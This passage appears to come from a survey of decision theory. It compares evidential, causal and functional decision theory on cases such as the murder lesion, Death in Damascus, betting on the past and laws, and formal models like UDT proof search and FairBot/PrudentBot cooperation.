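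FDT's verdict depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Soares and Levinstein prefer to define psychopaths as people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What Paul would do depends on his decision procedure, so if it returned "press", he would probably be a psychopath. FDT therefore recommends refraining, because pressing has an expected utility of −94.5 and refraining has 0. If psychopathy is instead a brain condition that influences behaviour but doesn't depend on what his procedure returns, FDT holds his chance of being a psychopath fixed and recommends pressing if it is below 1/11. Egan's story is compatible with both readings. Soares and Levinstein call theirs the most natural, but a critic may suspect that they chose it for the verdict it yields.

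### The murder lesion

In Egan's other well-known case, the common cause is explicit. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Killing him would be very good for her, and missing would be very bad. She is a trained shot and expects to hit. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and shaky hands, so most people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

Joyce adds numbers to the case and makes the shooter a public-spirited assassin whose target is a despot. One person in five has the lesion. Of those, 80% shoot and always miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot and always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends refraining. A CDT agent who starts from the population figure of 20% values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she initially favours it. As she grows surer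 that she will shoot, she also grows surer that she has the lesion. Shooting and refraining have equal value for her when her probability of having the lesion reaches 25%, and she is then about 32% likely to shoot.

Soares and Levinstein say that CDT has a 25% chance of shooting, regardless of how strong the correlation is. That figure is right only when the correlation is nearly perfect, so that the chance of shooting matches the chance of having the lesion. CDT agents would then average −7.5, compared with 0 for people who never shoot.

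In FDT, the lesion has to affect whether a person acts on the output of her decision procedure, because nothing in her brain can change what a fixed function returns. Soares and Levinstein suppose that some people shoot or refrain automatically, that the lesion makes automatic shooting more common, and that everyone else does what FDT recommends. Those who follow FDT have the lesion no more often than the general population, so shooting gains them 2 on average, and FDT recommends it. The bad average among shooters comes from the people who shoot automatically.

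This answer is coherent, though Egan considers it irrational. It also depends on the lesion not changing how often people follow FDT. If people with the lesion followed FDT more than one and a third times as often as people without it, more than a quarter of FDT's followers would have the lesion, and FDT would recommend refraining.

### Repairs to CDT

The equilibrium theories soften CDT's advice to press the button, but they stop short of Egan's view that Paul should not press it. Joyce permits Paul to press, Arntzenius has him press with a probability of 8.6%, and Armendt's advice depends on when Paul stops deliberating.

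William Harper proposed in 1986 that an agent should maximise causal expected utility among her ratifiable options. Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once Paul is sure he will choose it. If he has a random device that presses with the equilibrium probability, using it can be ratifiable. Weirich (1988) objects that agents can't always randomise freely. In one variant of the Damascus story, Death hunts down anyone who tosses a coin.

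Two later proposals compare how far each option falls short of the alternative. David James Barnett suggested in 2022 that ratifiability comes in degrees. Dmitri Gallow proposed in 2020 that an agent should consider what her act indicates about whether it can improve matters, and ignore what it indicates about how good the world already is. With only two options, both proposals lead to the same comparison. Paul should refrain, because if he presses he should think that refraining would have been better by 94.5, whereas if he refrains he should think that pressing would have been better by only 8.9.

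The same comparison favours staying in Damascus, by $999,000 to $1,001,000, and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers have nothing to regret. It gives the popular verdicts without EDT's concern for whether a choice is evidence of a lesion. However, Paul refrains while believing that pressing would do more good, and causal theorists criticise one-boxers for the same fault. They can answer that a one-boxer had an alternative without this fault and Paul does not.

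In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) suggests that people refrain because they dislike risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. If she reduces probabilities by squaring them, pressing is worth −100 + 110 × (1 − c)². This makes refraining stable in Solomon's own example, which has a larger penalty and a 5% chance that someone who refrains is a psychopath. Refraining isn't stable with the figures used here, because pressing is still worth 7.8 when c is 1%. The equilibrium probability of pressing falls only from 8.6% to about 3.9%. Risk aversion may explain part of the intuition, but a causal theorist would have to assume a good deal of risk aversion to explain all of it.

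### Paying for a coin

In other cases, an agent loses money by following CDT. A short encyclopaedia entry, *Death in Damascus*, adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. A CDT agent who thinks she has an even chance of survival buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she realises that Death will be there and sells the ticket back for a cent.

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) makes the journey to Aleppo free and lets the agent pay $1 to have a truly random coin choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. He will certainly find her if she doesn't buy it, but she has an even chance of surviving if she does. With survival still worth $1,000,000, EDT and FDT value buying the coin at $499,999 and choosing either city herself at nothing, so they recommend buying it.

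CDT recommends against paying for the coin. Whatever the agent believes about where Death is, her probabilities for the two cities add up to 1, so at least one city looks worth $500,000 or more. The coin looks worth $499,999, since it costs a dollar and can't change where Death is. Ahmed regards CDT's recommendation as a clear mistake, and it is hard to imagine anyone in the agent's position refusing to pay.

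In a blog post, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that Ahmed has made a favourable assumption. A CDT agent who ends up undecided must break the tie somehow, and Ahmed assumes that Death can predict how she will do it although he can't predict the coin. Schwarz compares all four possibilities. With the prizes used here, the average payoffs would be:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, if she stays undecided | EDT agent |
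|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks the tie | $500,000 | $499,999 |
| Only the coin | $500,000 | $0 |
| Only how she breaks the tie | $0 | $499,999 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in two of these cases, and EDT in one. But Ahmed needs only one case in which CDT goes wrong, and Schwarz doesn't defend CDT by counting cases. He argues that in Ahmed's case CDT doesn't recommend indecision, because an undecided agent is certain to die and every alternative looks better. It doesn't recommend the coin either, since an agent sure of buying it would save a dollar by going straight to Aleppo. No option is stable, and decision theory may have nothing to recommend. He adds that if CDT needs a further rule for such cases, the rule could be to choose the state with the best prospects, which is being resolved to buy the coin.

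Solomon defends indifference between the coin and the cities when the coin is free. The coin raises the agent's chance of survival from zero to one half if Death is in the city she would otherwise have chosen, and lowers it from one to one half if Death is in the other city. The agent thinks these cases equally likely, so she gains nothing by using the coin. The argument works only if she ignores what she knows about Death's record, since an infallible Death is never in the other city. Solomon accepts that risk aversion doesn't help here.

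Soares and Levinstein also devised a case that none of the equilibrium theories can address. Death now predicts which of three places the agent will be in. Damascus and Aleppo are each worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 otherwise. Climbing Mount Olympus is worth $500 if Death is there, because the gods grant a conversation to people who die on the mountain, and −$1 if he is not. Wherever Death is, Olympus pays less than either city, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500, while CDT agents go to a city, where they die and get $0. This result will not persuade a committed two-boxer, who already accepts that following dominance can leave her poorer.

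### Two boxes at a dollar each

Causal theorists can say that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem never lose money and only win less than one-boxers. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a CDT agent accepts at an expected loss, although it could decline. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the agent's choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box she predicted the agent would not buy.

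Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the agent's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. But whichever box she buys is full only 25% of the time, so she loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. EDT recommends buying neither box, and so does FDT if the seller forecasts her choice by modelling her.

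The seller can profit even if she predicts purchases with only 55% accuracy, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. They cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost.

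They then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The agent knows that it will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose an average of 25 cents, so under CDT it should pay the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Causal theorists usually excuse changes in CDT's advice by pointing to an event between the two choices, such as the Predictor's forecast. Here nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the purchase has a different value under CDT on Tuesday only because it is then the agent's present choice.

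Tossing a fair coin would make the buyer unpredictable and gain her 50 cents on average, and a causal theorist might insist that a rational buyer would do so. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, and the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she sees the buyer randomise. A computer program also could not hide its choices from a seller who had its code.

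Unless the agent can randomise, ratifiability doesn't help her, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, she prefers the other, and if she is sure she will decline, she thinks both are probably full, so she prefers to buy one. If on Monday she chose a policy for both days, she would refuse to pay the 20 cents but would still buy a box on Tuesday. Solomon's risk-averse agent does little better. If she squares probabilities and the seller's errors are split evenly between the other two options, she reaches equilibrium with only about a 5% chance of declining.

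Oesterheld and Conitzer find more promise in letting the agent consider several sets of probabilities, some in which box 1 is probably empty and others in which box 2 is. If she judges each act by the set that is worst for it, she buys neither box. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better under every set. With a wide enough range of probabilities, she would also buy Ahmed's coin and not press Paul's button. But this caution would make her refuse some good bets. Suppose a seller who predicted nothing had put $3 in one of two boxes. If the agent had no idea which box it was and no coin to toss, she would refuse to pay $1 for either.

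## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

The seller of the two boxes profits only because she can predict her customer. Arif Ahmed devised two cases in which CDT seems to give bad advice even though nobody predicts anything. Both rely on determinism, the view that the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. If determinism is true, the world was already in a state ten million years ago that would lead to whatever the agent does today. The agent's act is perfect evidence about that past state but has no effect on it.

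### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed (2010) describes an agent who is certain that determinism is true and must take one of two bets on a proposition, P. P is the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Let q be her probability for P. Since she can't affect the past, CDT values Bet 1 at q × $10 − (1 − q) × $1, or 11q − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 at 11q − 10 dollars. Bet 1's value is $9 higher whatever q is, so CDT's advice is as stable here as in Newcomb's problem. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT recommends Bet 2 because the second result is better.

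Ahmed also describes Bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature. The agent could win it only if the laws failed in the next few minutes, and she is certain that they won't.

The payoffs are the same as in a Newcomb problem with a perfect Predictor, a $10 entrance fee, $9 in box A, and either $11 or nothing in box B. The fee turns a smaller gain into a loss, but it doesn't affect which choice is better because it is the same for every choice. Anyone who would take both boxes from a perfect Predictor therefore needs a special reason to take Bet 2. Ahmed replies that a causal theorist can dismiss perfect Predictors as fantasy, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. He adds that everyone he has asked, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2, and that the causal theorists among them insisted that CDT must recommend it too.

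Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that the wording influences these answers. On an everyday reading, the agent can make P false by taking Bet 1, since if she takes it, nothing can have caused her to take Bet 2. On that reading, CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed's precise version blocks this reading. The agent takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it, and P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, entails that she lowers her hand. That state is the same whichever bet she takes.

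How the bookmaker settles the bets also matters. If he watches her hand, he is in effect paying her $1 to lower it and charging her $1 to raise it, and every theory recommends lowering it. If the payment instead depends on the ancient state itself, Schwarz leans towards Bet 1. His points are a good reason to discount Ahmed's informal survey, but they don't make the certain loss easier to accept.

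### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed's other case comes from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013). In the version in Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), a scientist is almost certain of a deterministic theory, L. She must end a paper by either endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. Suppose she is 99% sure of L and her choice gives her no evidence about whether L is true. Under EDT, endorsing L then has a value of 0.99 and denying it has a value of 0.01. Endorsing L seems obviously correct, and even Schwarz agrees.

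CDT has difficulty with these bets because of what it has an agent suppose about the act she won't perform. Most causal theorists follow David Lewis's account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. On this account, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small breach of the laws of nature, such as the firing of one extra neuron, would have led to the different act.

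If L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it, the past and L together determine that she will. Had she denied L, it would have been violated and therefore false, so her denial would have been correct. By the same reasoning, if L is true and she is going to deny it, L would have been false had she endorsed it.

| | Endorsing L would be | Denying L would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will endorse it | right | right |
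| L is true and she will deny it | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | wrong | right |

The last row assumes that a false theory would still have been false if she had acted differently. If she is 90% sure that she will endorse L, endorsing has a value of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and denying has 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901. CDT thus recommends denying L unless she is certain of it.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of supposing an act can give both of the answers a causal theorist wants, so a better account would not solve the problem.

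His agent thinks that a deterministic theory, D, is more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, given D, leads her to raise her hand now. In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true, whether or not she raises her hand, and a small prize if she keeps her hand down. The second is a Newcomb problem, in which H being true corresponds to box B being full, and keeping her hand down corresponds to two-boxing.

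The proof covers every theory that values an act by supposing that the agent performs it, as EDT and the standard versions of CDT do. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. If she should keep her hand down however large the large prize is, H must be no more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down.
2. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so D is no more likely than H.
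3. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false, so H is no more likely than the falsity of D.
4. Therefore D is no more likely to be true if she raises her hand than it is to be false if she keeps it down, and endorsing D is no better than denying it.

EDT avoids the dilemma by recommending one-boxing. A causal theorist has to deny D, give up two-boxing in this problem, or stop valuing acts by supposition. Elga is a causal theorist and wishes he did not have to choose.

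Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, objects that the proof assumes the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. As in Death in Damascus, her probabilities can shift while she deliberates, and the prizes affect the direction of the shift. Fusco imagines someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% sure that she will stay there tonight. A Predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it expected her to go. Staying looks worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so she becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better.

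Suppose instead that a Predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and that $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. She then goes to Secaucus for the same reason a two-boxer takes both boxes, since going earns her $5 more whatever the Predictor did. She starts both problems with the same probabilities but ends with different ones. Fusco argues that Elga's agent can likewise become sure of raising her hand in one problem and of keeping it down in the other.

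This shows that the two problems need not share their final probabilities, but the last three steps of the argument hold for any probabilities the agent might reach. As long as supposing a different act leaves H equally likely, endorsing D looks no better than denying it at any stage of her deliberation. To endorse D, Fusco's agent would have to hold D fixed in one problem and H in the other. Elga considers such a switch and doubts that anyone can say in general which to hold fixed, especially when one decision combines the two problems. Fusco points out that in a combined problem, keeping one's hand down no longer dominates unless the small prize is worth more than endorsing D, so a two-boxer may choose either act.

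### What to hold fixed

Schwarz described the underlying difficulty in an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*. CDT has an agent hold fixed whatever she can't affect, which includes both the past and the laws. Under determinism, the two together leave room for only one act. Causal theorists can respond in several ways, all of which keep two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem:

| On the supposition that she acts differently | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws |
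|---|---|---|
| The past is the same and a law fails | Bet 1 | deny L |
| The laws are the same and the past differs slightly | Bet 2 | endorse L |
| Both are the same, which is a contradiction | Bet 1 | endorse L |

Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman defend the account in the middle row. The differences in the past would be microscopic, so they wouldn't normally affect a Predictor's forecast. This account gives both answers Ahmed wants, but it fails in similar cases. Williamson and Sandgren describe a determinist with excellent evidence that the universe was once in some exact state. On this account, if she had acted differently, the universe would never have been in that state, so CDT permits her to deny what she firmly believes. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* keeps Ahmed's payoffs but rewords P so that its truth depends on the laws, not the past. The account then holds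 P fixed, and CDT recommends Bet 1 again.

Williamson and Sandgren prefer to hold both the past and the laws fixed, and give two ways of doing so. The first allows the supposed situation to be impossible. The past and L lead the scientist to endorse L, but she denies it, and the contradiction is confined as far as possible to the moment of choice. L remains true, so her denial is wrong. The second treats her as betting on the laws of the actual world, which don't depend on how she acts. If someone insists that the bet is about the laws of whatever world she would then be in, Williamson and Sandgren can reply that she doesn't face a genuine decision.

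Under both methods, CDT still recommends Bet 1 in Betting on the Past, and Williamson and Sandgren consider this recommendation a mistake. The second method also causes a problem with a simpler bet, which costs the agent $10 if she actually takes it and pays her $100 if she actually doesn't. If q is her probability of taking the bet, CDT values taking it at 100 − 110q dollars. CDT therefore recommends the bet to anyone less than about 91% sure of taking it, although everyone who takes it loses $10.

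*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) adds a step before the calculation to deal with these cases. The agent discards any combination of act and state that she is certain would break the actual laws, and adjusts her probabilities for the rest. In Betting on the Past, this leaves only a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 gain for Bet 2. In Betting on the Laws, she doesn't know which act L rules out, so she discards nothing and endorses L. She also discards nothing when the Predictor is only 99% accurate, so she takes both boxes.

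Most causal theorists probably want these verdicts, but the verdicts depend heavily on certainty. Suppose her choice of bet matched the past in only 99 cases out of 100. Bet 1 would then lose 89 cents on average, and Bet 2 would gain 89 cents. If only certainty justifies discarding an outcome, she would go back to Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a lower threshold, but any particular figure would look arbitrary. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that their theory always recommends two-boxing, as they intend it to.

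### Is there a decision to make?

James Joyce denies that the agent in Betting on the Past has a real choice. Every state she considers already settles her act, so when she asks which state is actual, she is only finding out what she will do. He allows that people make real choices in a deterministic world, because someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can think about rain without considering states that settle her decision.

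Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about a deterministic proposition should mean that a choice is no longer a choice. They also describe an agent offered two bets. The first would cost her $100 in one possible past and pay her $200 in another, and either past would lead her to take it. The second is sure to win her $100. Someone who thinks the costly past far more likely should plainly get different advice from someone who thinks the profitable one more likely, but on Joyce's view neither has a decision to make.

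Fusco reads Joyce as setting aside the possibilities in which the deterministic theory L is true. In Betting on the Laws, this would leave the scientist with only those in which L is false, so she should deny L even though she is almost certain of it. According to Schwarz, Joyce accepts this conclusion, but it is a serious drawback of avoiding Bet 1 this way.

Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) that the difficulty extends well beyond these bets. If an agent's choice might be predetermined, some combinations of act and state are contradictory, and she can't sensibly assign them utilities. But a two-boxer's reasoning gives these combinations some probability, so the expected utilities of her acts are undefined. Schwarz is now tempted to say that there is no fact about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the required suppositions are undefined.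 In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Dmitri Gallow makes a related argument about agents who know in advance what their choices will lead to, attributing the problem to theories of supposition rather than to CDT. This protects CDT's guiding idea but doesn't help the scientist decide what to do about her paper.

Kment combines EDT with CDT. An agent should evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence settle her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then average the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. A convinced determinist then takes Bet 2. However, if the weights are simply these probabilities, hardly anyone should take both boxes. With the usual figures, one-boxing is $979,000 better under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT, so a probability of about 0.1% that her act is predetermined is enough to favour one-boxing.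 Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the dominance principle behind two-boxing.

### What FDT implies

One has to infer FDT's advice from its formula. Finding out whether an ancient state and the laws together lead to Bet 2 would mean working through everything that follows from them, including the agent's deliberation. The truth of P therefore depends on what her decision procedure returns, much as a Predictor's forecast does. If the procedure returned "Bet 1", the same ancient state would not have led to Bet 2, and P would be false. FDT therefore compares losing $1 on Bet 1 with gaining $1 on Bet 2, and recommends Bet 2. The agent only has to imagine that a mathematical fact about what the ancient state leads to was different, not that any particle was in a different place.

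Whether L is true doesn't depend on what the scientist's procedure returns, so FDT recommends endorsing L. In Elga's Newcomb problem, an FDT agent one-boxes, as an EDT agent does. She raises her hand and gives up the small prize, and so avoids Elga's dilemma.

Which bet is better may depend on how P is worded. Schwarz would ideally replace P with a long list of possible ancient states. Whether the actual state is on a given list has nothing to do with the agent's procedure, so Bet 1 is better. But if someone compiled the list by working out which states lead her to take Bet 2, its contents depend on her procedure's output, and Bet 2 is better again.

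## Writing the cases as causal graphs, programs and logical formulas

Most of the stories so far leave open what depends on what. The answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, for example, depends on how someone drew up a list of ancient states. Writing a case in a formal language forces its author to settle such questions. Decision theorists have used causal graphs, computer programs and logical formulas for this, and Newcomb's problem and the twin case can be written in all three.

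### A graph with a node for the policy

The simplest graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows from the first two to the third. It doesn't explain why the decision and the prediction usually match, since neither causes the other. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli explain the match by adding a node for the agent's policy, which they call her decision rule. A *mechanised* graph gives every ordinary variable a second node for the mechanism that determines it. Two chains of arrows matter here:

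- policy → decision → payoff
- policy → forecasting method → prediction → payoff

Sjölander's structural equations could express the same links. The advantage of the graph is that one can point to the place where each theory acts:

- An EDT agent conditions on the decision. Learning that she one-boxes tells her about her policy, and her policy tells her about the prediction.
- A CDT agent intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from policy to decision, so the supposed act tells her nothing about the prediction.
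- An FDT agent intervenes on the policy, and the change travels down both chains.

The graph also shows where the probability q in the CDT calculation comes from. If r is the agent's probability that her policy is to one-box, and the Predictor is 99% accurate, then q = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r). Intervening on the decision does not change r, so it does not change q either.

When both boxes are transparent, the graph needs another arrow, from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees what the Predictor did. An EDT agent conditions on this observation, which closes the second chain, and so takes both boxes. The chain stays open for an FDT agent, who doesn't condition on it. The prediction has to depend on the policy, because the arrows would form a loop if it depended on the decision.

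### Six theories

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues separate. FDT is updateless, while CDT is *updateful*, meaning that it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed. The two also differ in what they count as an effect. An updateless or updateful agent can condition, intervene in a graph of physical causes, or intervene in a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence, which makes six theories in all.

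| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition on act and observation | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | intervene on act, condition on observation | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | as CDT, with logical arrows | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | condition on policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
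| Updateless CDT | intervene on policy | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | as updateless CDT, with logical arrows | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's policy physically causes the prediction, but it defects against the twin because the agent's policy does not cause the twin's. In this version of the twin case, both players are programs with the same source code, which a compiler turns into a policy for each of them. On the physical reading, "changing my policy" means altering the compiled program in the agent's own machine. The twin's machine is unaffected, so defecting still dominates. On the logical reading, it means supposing that this source code compiles differently everywhere. The twin's policy then changes too, so cooperating is better. Ignoring observations makes no difference here, because neither twin observes anything before choosing.

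The entry for updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what the Predictor examined. If it examined the agent's source code and never saw the compiled policy, the code is a common cause of the policy and the prediction, as in the twin case, and updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes. Retro blackmail has the same structure, so a CDT agent that ranks whole policies still pays the blackmailer.

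Updateful FDT was apparently new when MacDermott and colleagues described it. It gives the same answers as EDT in the table, but they expect the two to disagree about XOR blackmail, where EDT pays. Whether the theories disagree depends on the order of the steps, and the formula can be read either way. If the agent first fixes her beliefs about the termites in light of the letter and then supposes an act, she refuses. If she first supposes refusing and then conditions on having received the letter, she infers that she has termites, as an EDT agent does, and pays.

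### Where the arrows come from

An EDT agent can estimate the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A CDT agent needs an experiment in which someone randomly assigns acts to such agents in a way the Predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign policies instead. FDT has no corresponding experiment, because nobody can make a piece of source code compile differently everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. Explaining this would take something like a formal theory of logical causation.

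They suggest updateless EDT as a substitute. It needs only statistics about policies, and it seems to disagree with FDT only about questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. But policies are harder to observe than acts. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing box B full will hardly ever see it full, so an onlooker rarely learns her policy.

Recognising copies of the agent would not be enough to draw FDT's graph either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, provided the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act. A search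 for copies of the algorithm would miss this opponent and leave the arrow out.

Cooper and colleagues write such links as a function from the agent's policy to the policy of each thing that depends on it. For an exact copy, the function returns the agent's own policy. For a 99% accurate Predictor facing an agent who one-boxes with probability p, it can return a policy that predicts one-boxing with probability 0.98p + 0.01. This states the dependence exactly, but someone has to supply the function.

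### A world program that calls the agent

If the world is a program, an agent can derive from the code how the outcome depends on its action. Vladimir Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which develops an idea he worked out with Nesov, writes Newcomb's problem as a program U that calls the agent's program A. In the version below, output 1 means taking only box B and output 2 means taking both boxes.

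```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The first call to A is the Predictor's forecast, and the second is the agent's choice. Both calls run the same program, so their outputs match without an arrow between them. In the twin case, the world program calls A once for each player and looks up the payoff. The players always make the same choice, so the world program can return only $1,000,000 or $1,000.

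The agent has the source code of both programs. It reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Slepnev also gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops, and which can therefore tell the agent whether a statement has a proof. (Agents with limited computing power face further problems.) The agent then follows three steps:

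1. If there is a proof that A does not output some act, output that act at once.
2. For each act a, find a payoff u such that there is a proof of "if A outputs a, then U returns u".
3. Output the act with the highest u.

If A outputs 1, U fills box B and returns $1,000,000. If A outputs 2, U leaves the box empty and returns $1,000. Both statements can be proved from U's code without knowing how A works, so the agent finds the proofs, outputs 1 and gets the million.

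Such proofs can be spurious. If arithmetic proves that A won't output 1, it also proves that outputting 1 would pay nothing, or any other sum, because a false assumption implies everything. Step 1 guards against this, because a proof that A won't output some act would make A output that act, and the axioms would then have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists, and each act has just one provable payoff.

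The agent also doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If someone rewrote the Predictor's part of U, the agent would still take one box, provided the two versions could be proved equivalent in arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein apply a similar agent to retro blackmail. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, as soon as some policy provably leads to the outcome it is considering, outputs that policy. The researcher's copy of the code would refuse if the agent did, so refusing provably leads to no loss, and the agent refuses.

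FDT requires a map of what depends on the agent's decision but doesn't supply one. Proof search makes progress on this problem by finding those dependences automatically, but the agent needs the exact source code of its world, which nobody has when making real-world decisions.

### Replacing the oracle with logic

In simple worlds, provability logic can replace the oracle. It has an operator, □ ("box"), that means "arithmetic proves that", and rules for reasoning with it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate the programs into formulas of this logic. A world program can run the agent, so the agent's act may appear in the world's formula without a box. The agent can't run the world that contains it and can only prove things about it, so every statement in the agent's formula about the world or the agent's own act must be inside a box.

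Let A mean "the agent takes only box B" and M mean "the agent gets the million". Newcomb's problem, with a perfect Predictor, is then M ↔ A, where the double arrow means "if and only if". Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes a simple agent that acts if and only if it can prove that acting leads to the outcome it wants:

A ↔ □(A → M)

Since M is equivalent to A in this world, the formula becomes A ↔ □(A → A). "If A then A" is provable, so A is true and the agent takes one box. The twin case has the same formulas, with A meaning "the program cooperates" and M meaning "both players cooperate".

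If taking both boxes earned the million instead, the agent's formula would become A ↔ □(not A). A would be true only if it were provably false in arithmetic. If arithmetic proves only truths, A is false, so the agent takes both boxes and gets the million. Equations of this kind always have one solution, up to provable equivalence, because the agent's act appears on the right-hand side only inside the provability operator □, and an ordinary computer can find that solution.

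### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

This method also works when the players in a prisoner's dilemma are not copies of each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one trivial change, and two programs that simulate each other before choosing would run forever. The paper's *FairBot* instead cooperates if and only if it is provable in arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

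When FairBot meets its copy, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the matter. It states that if arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then arithmetic proves X. One might have expected arithmetic to vouch for its own proofs of any statement whatever, but it can do so only for statements it already proves. The argument then runs as follows:

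1. Let X be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
2. If X is provable, FairBot has the proof it looks for and cooperates, which makes X true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X.
5. Both FairBots therefore cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. Each cooperates if arithmetic proves that the other does. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

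The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. By the same argument, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects will defect against its copy. Löb's theorem therefore shows only that programs of a certain design achieve cooperation, not that rationality requires it.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with *PrudentBot*, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. An agent of this general type needs some test of how the opponent treats a third program, because if it considers only how the opponent treats the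 agent itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with the program that always cooperates.

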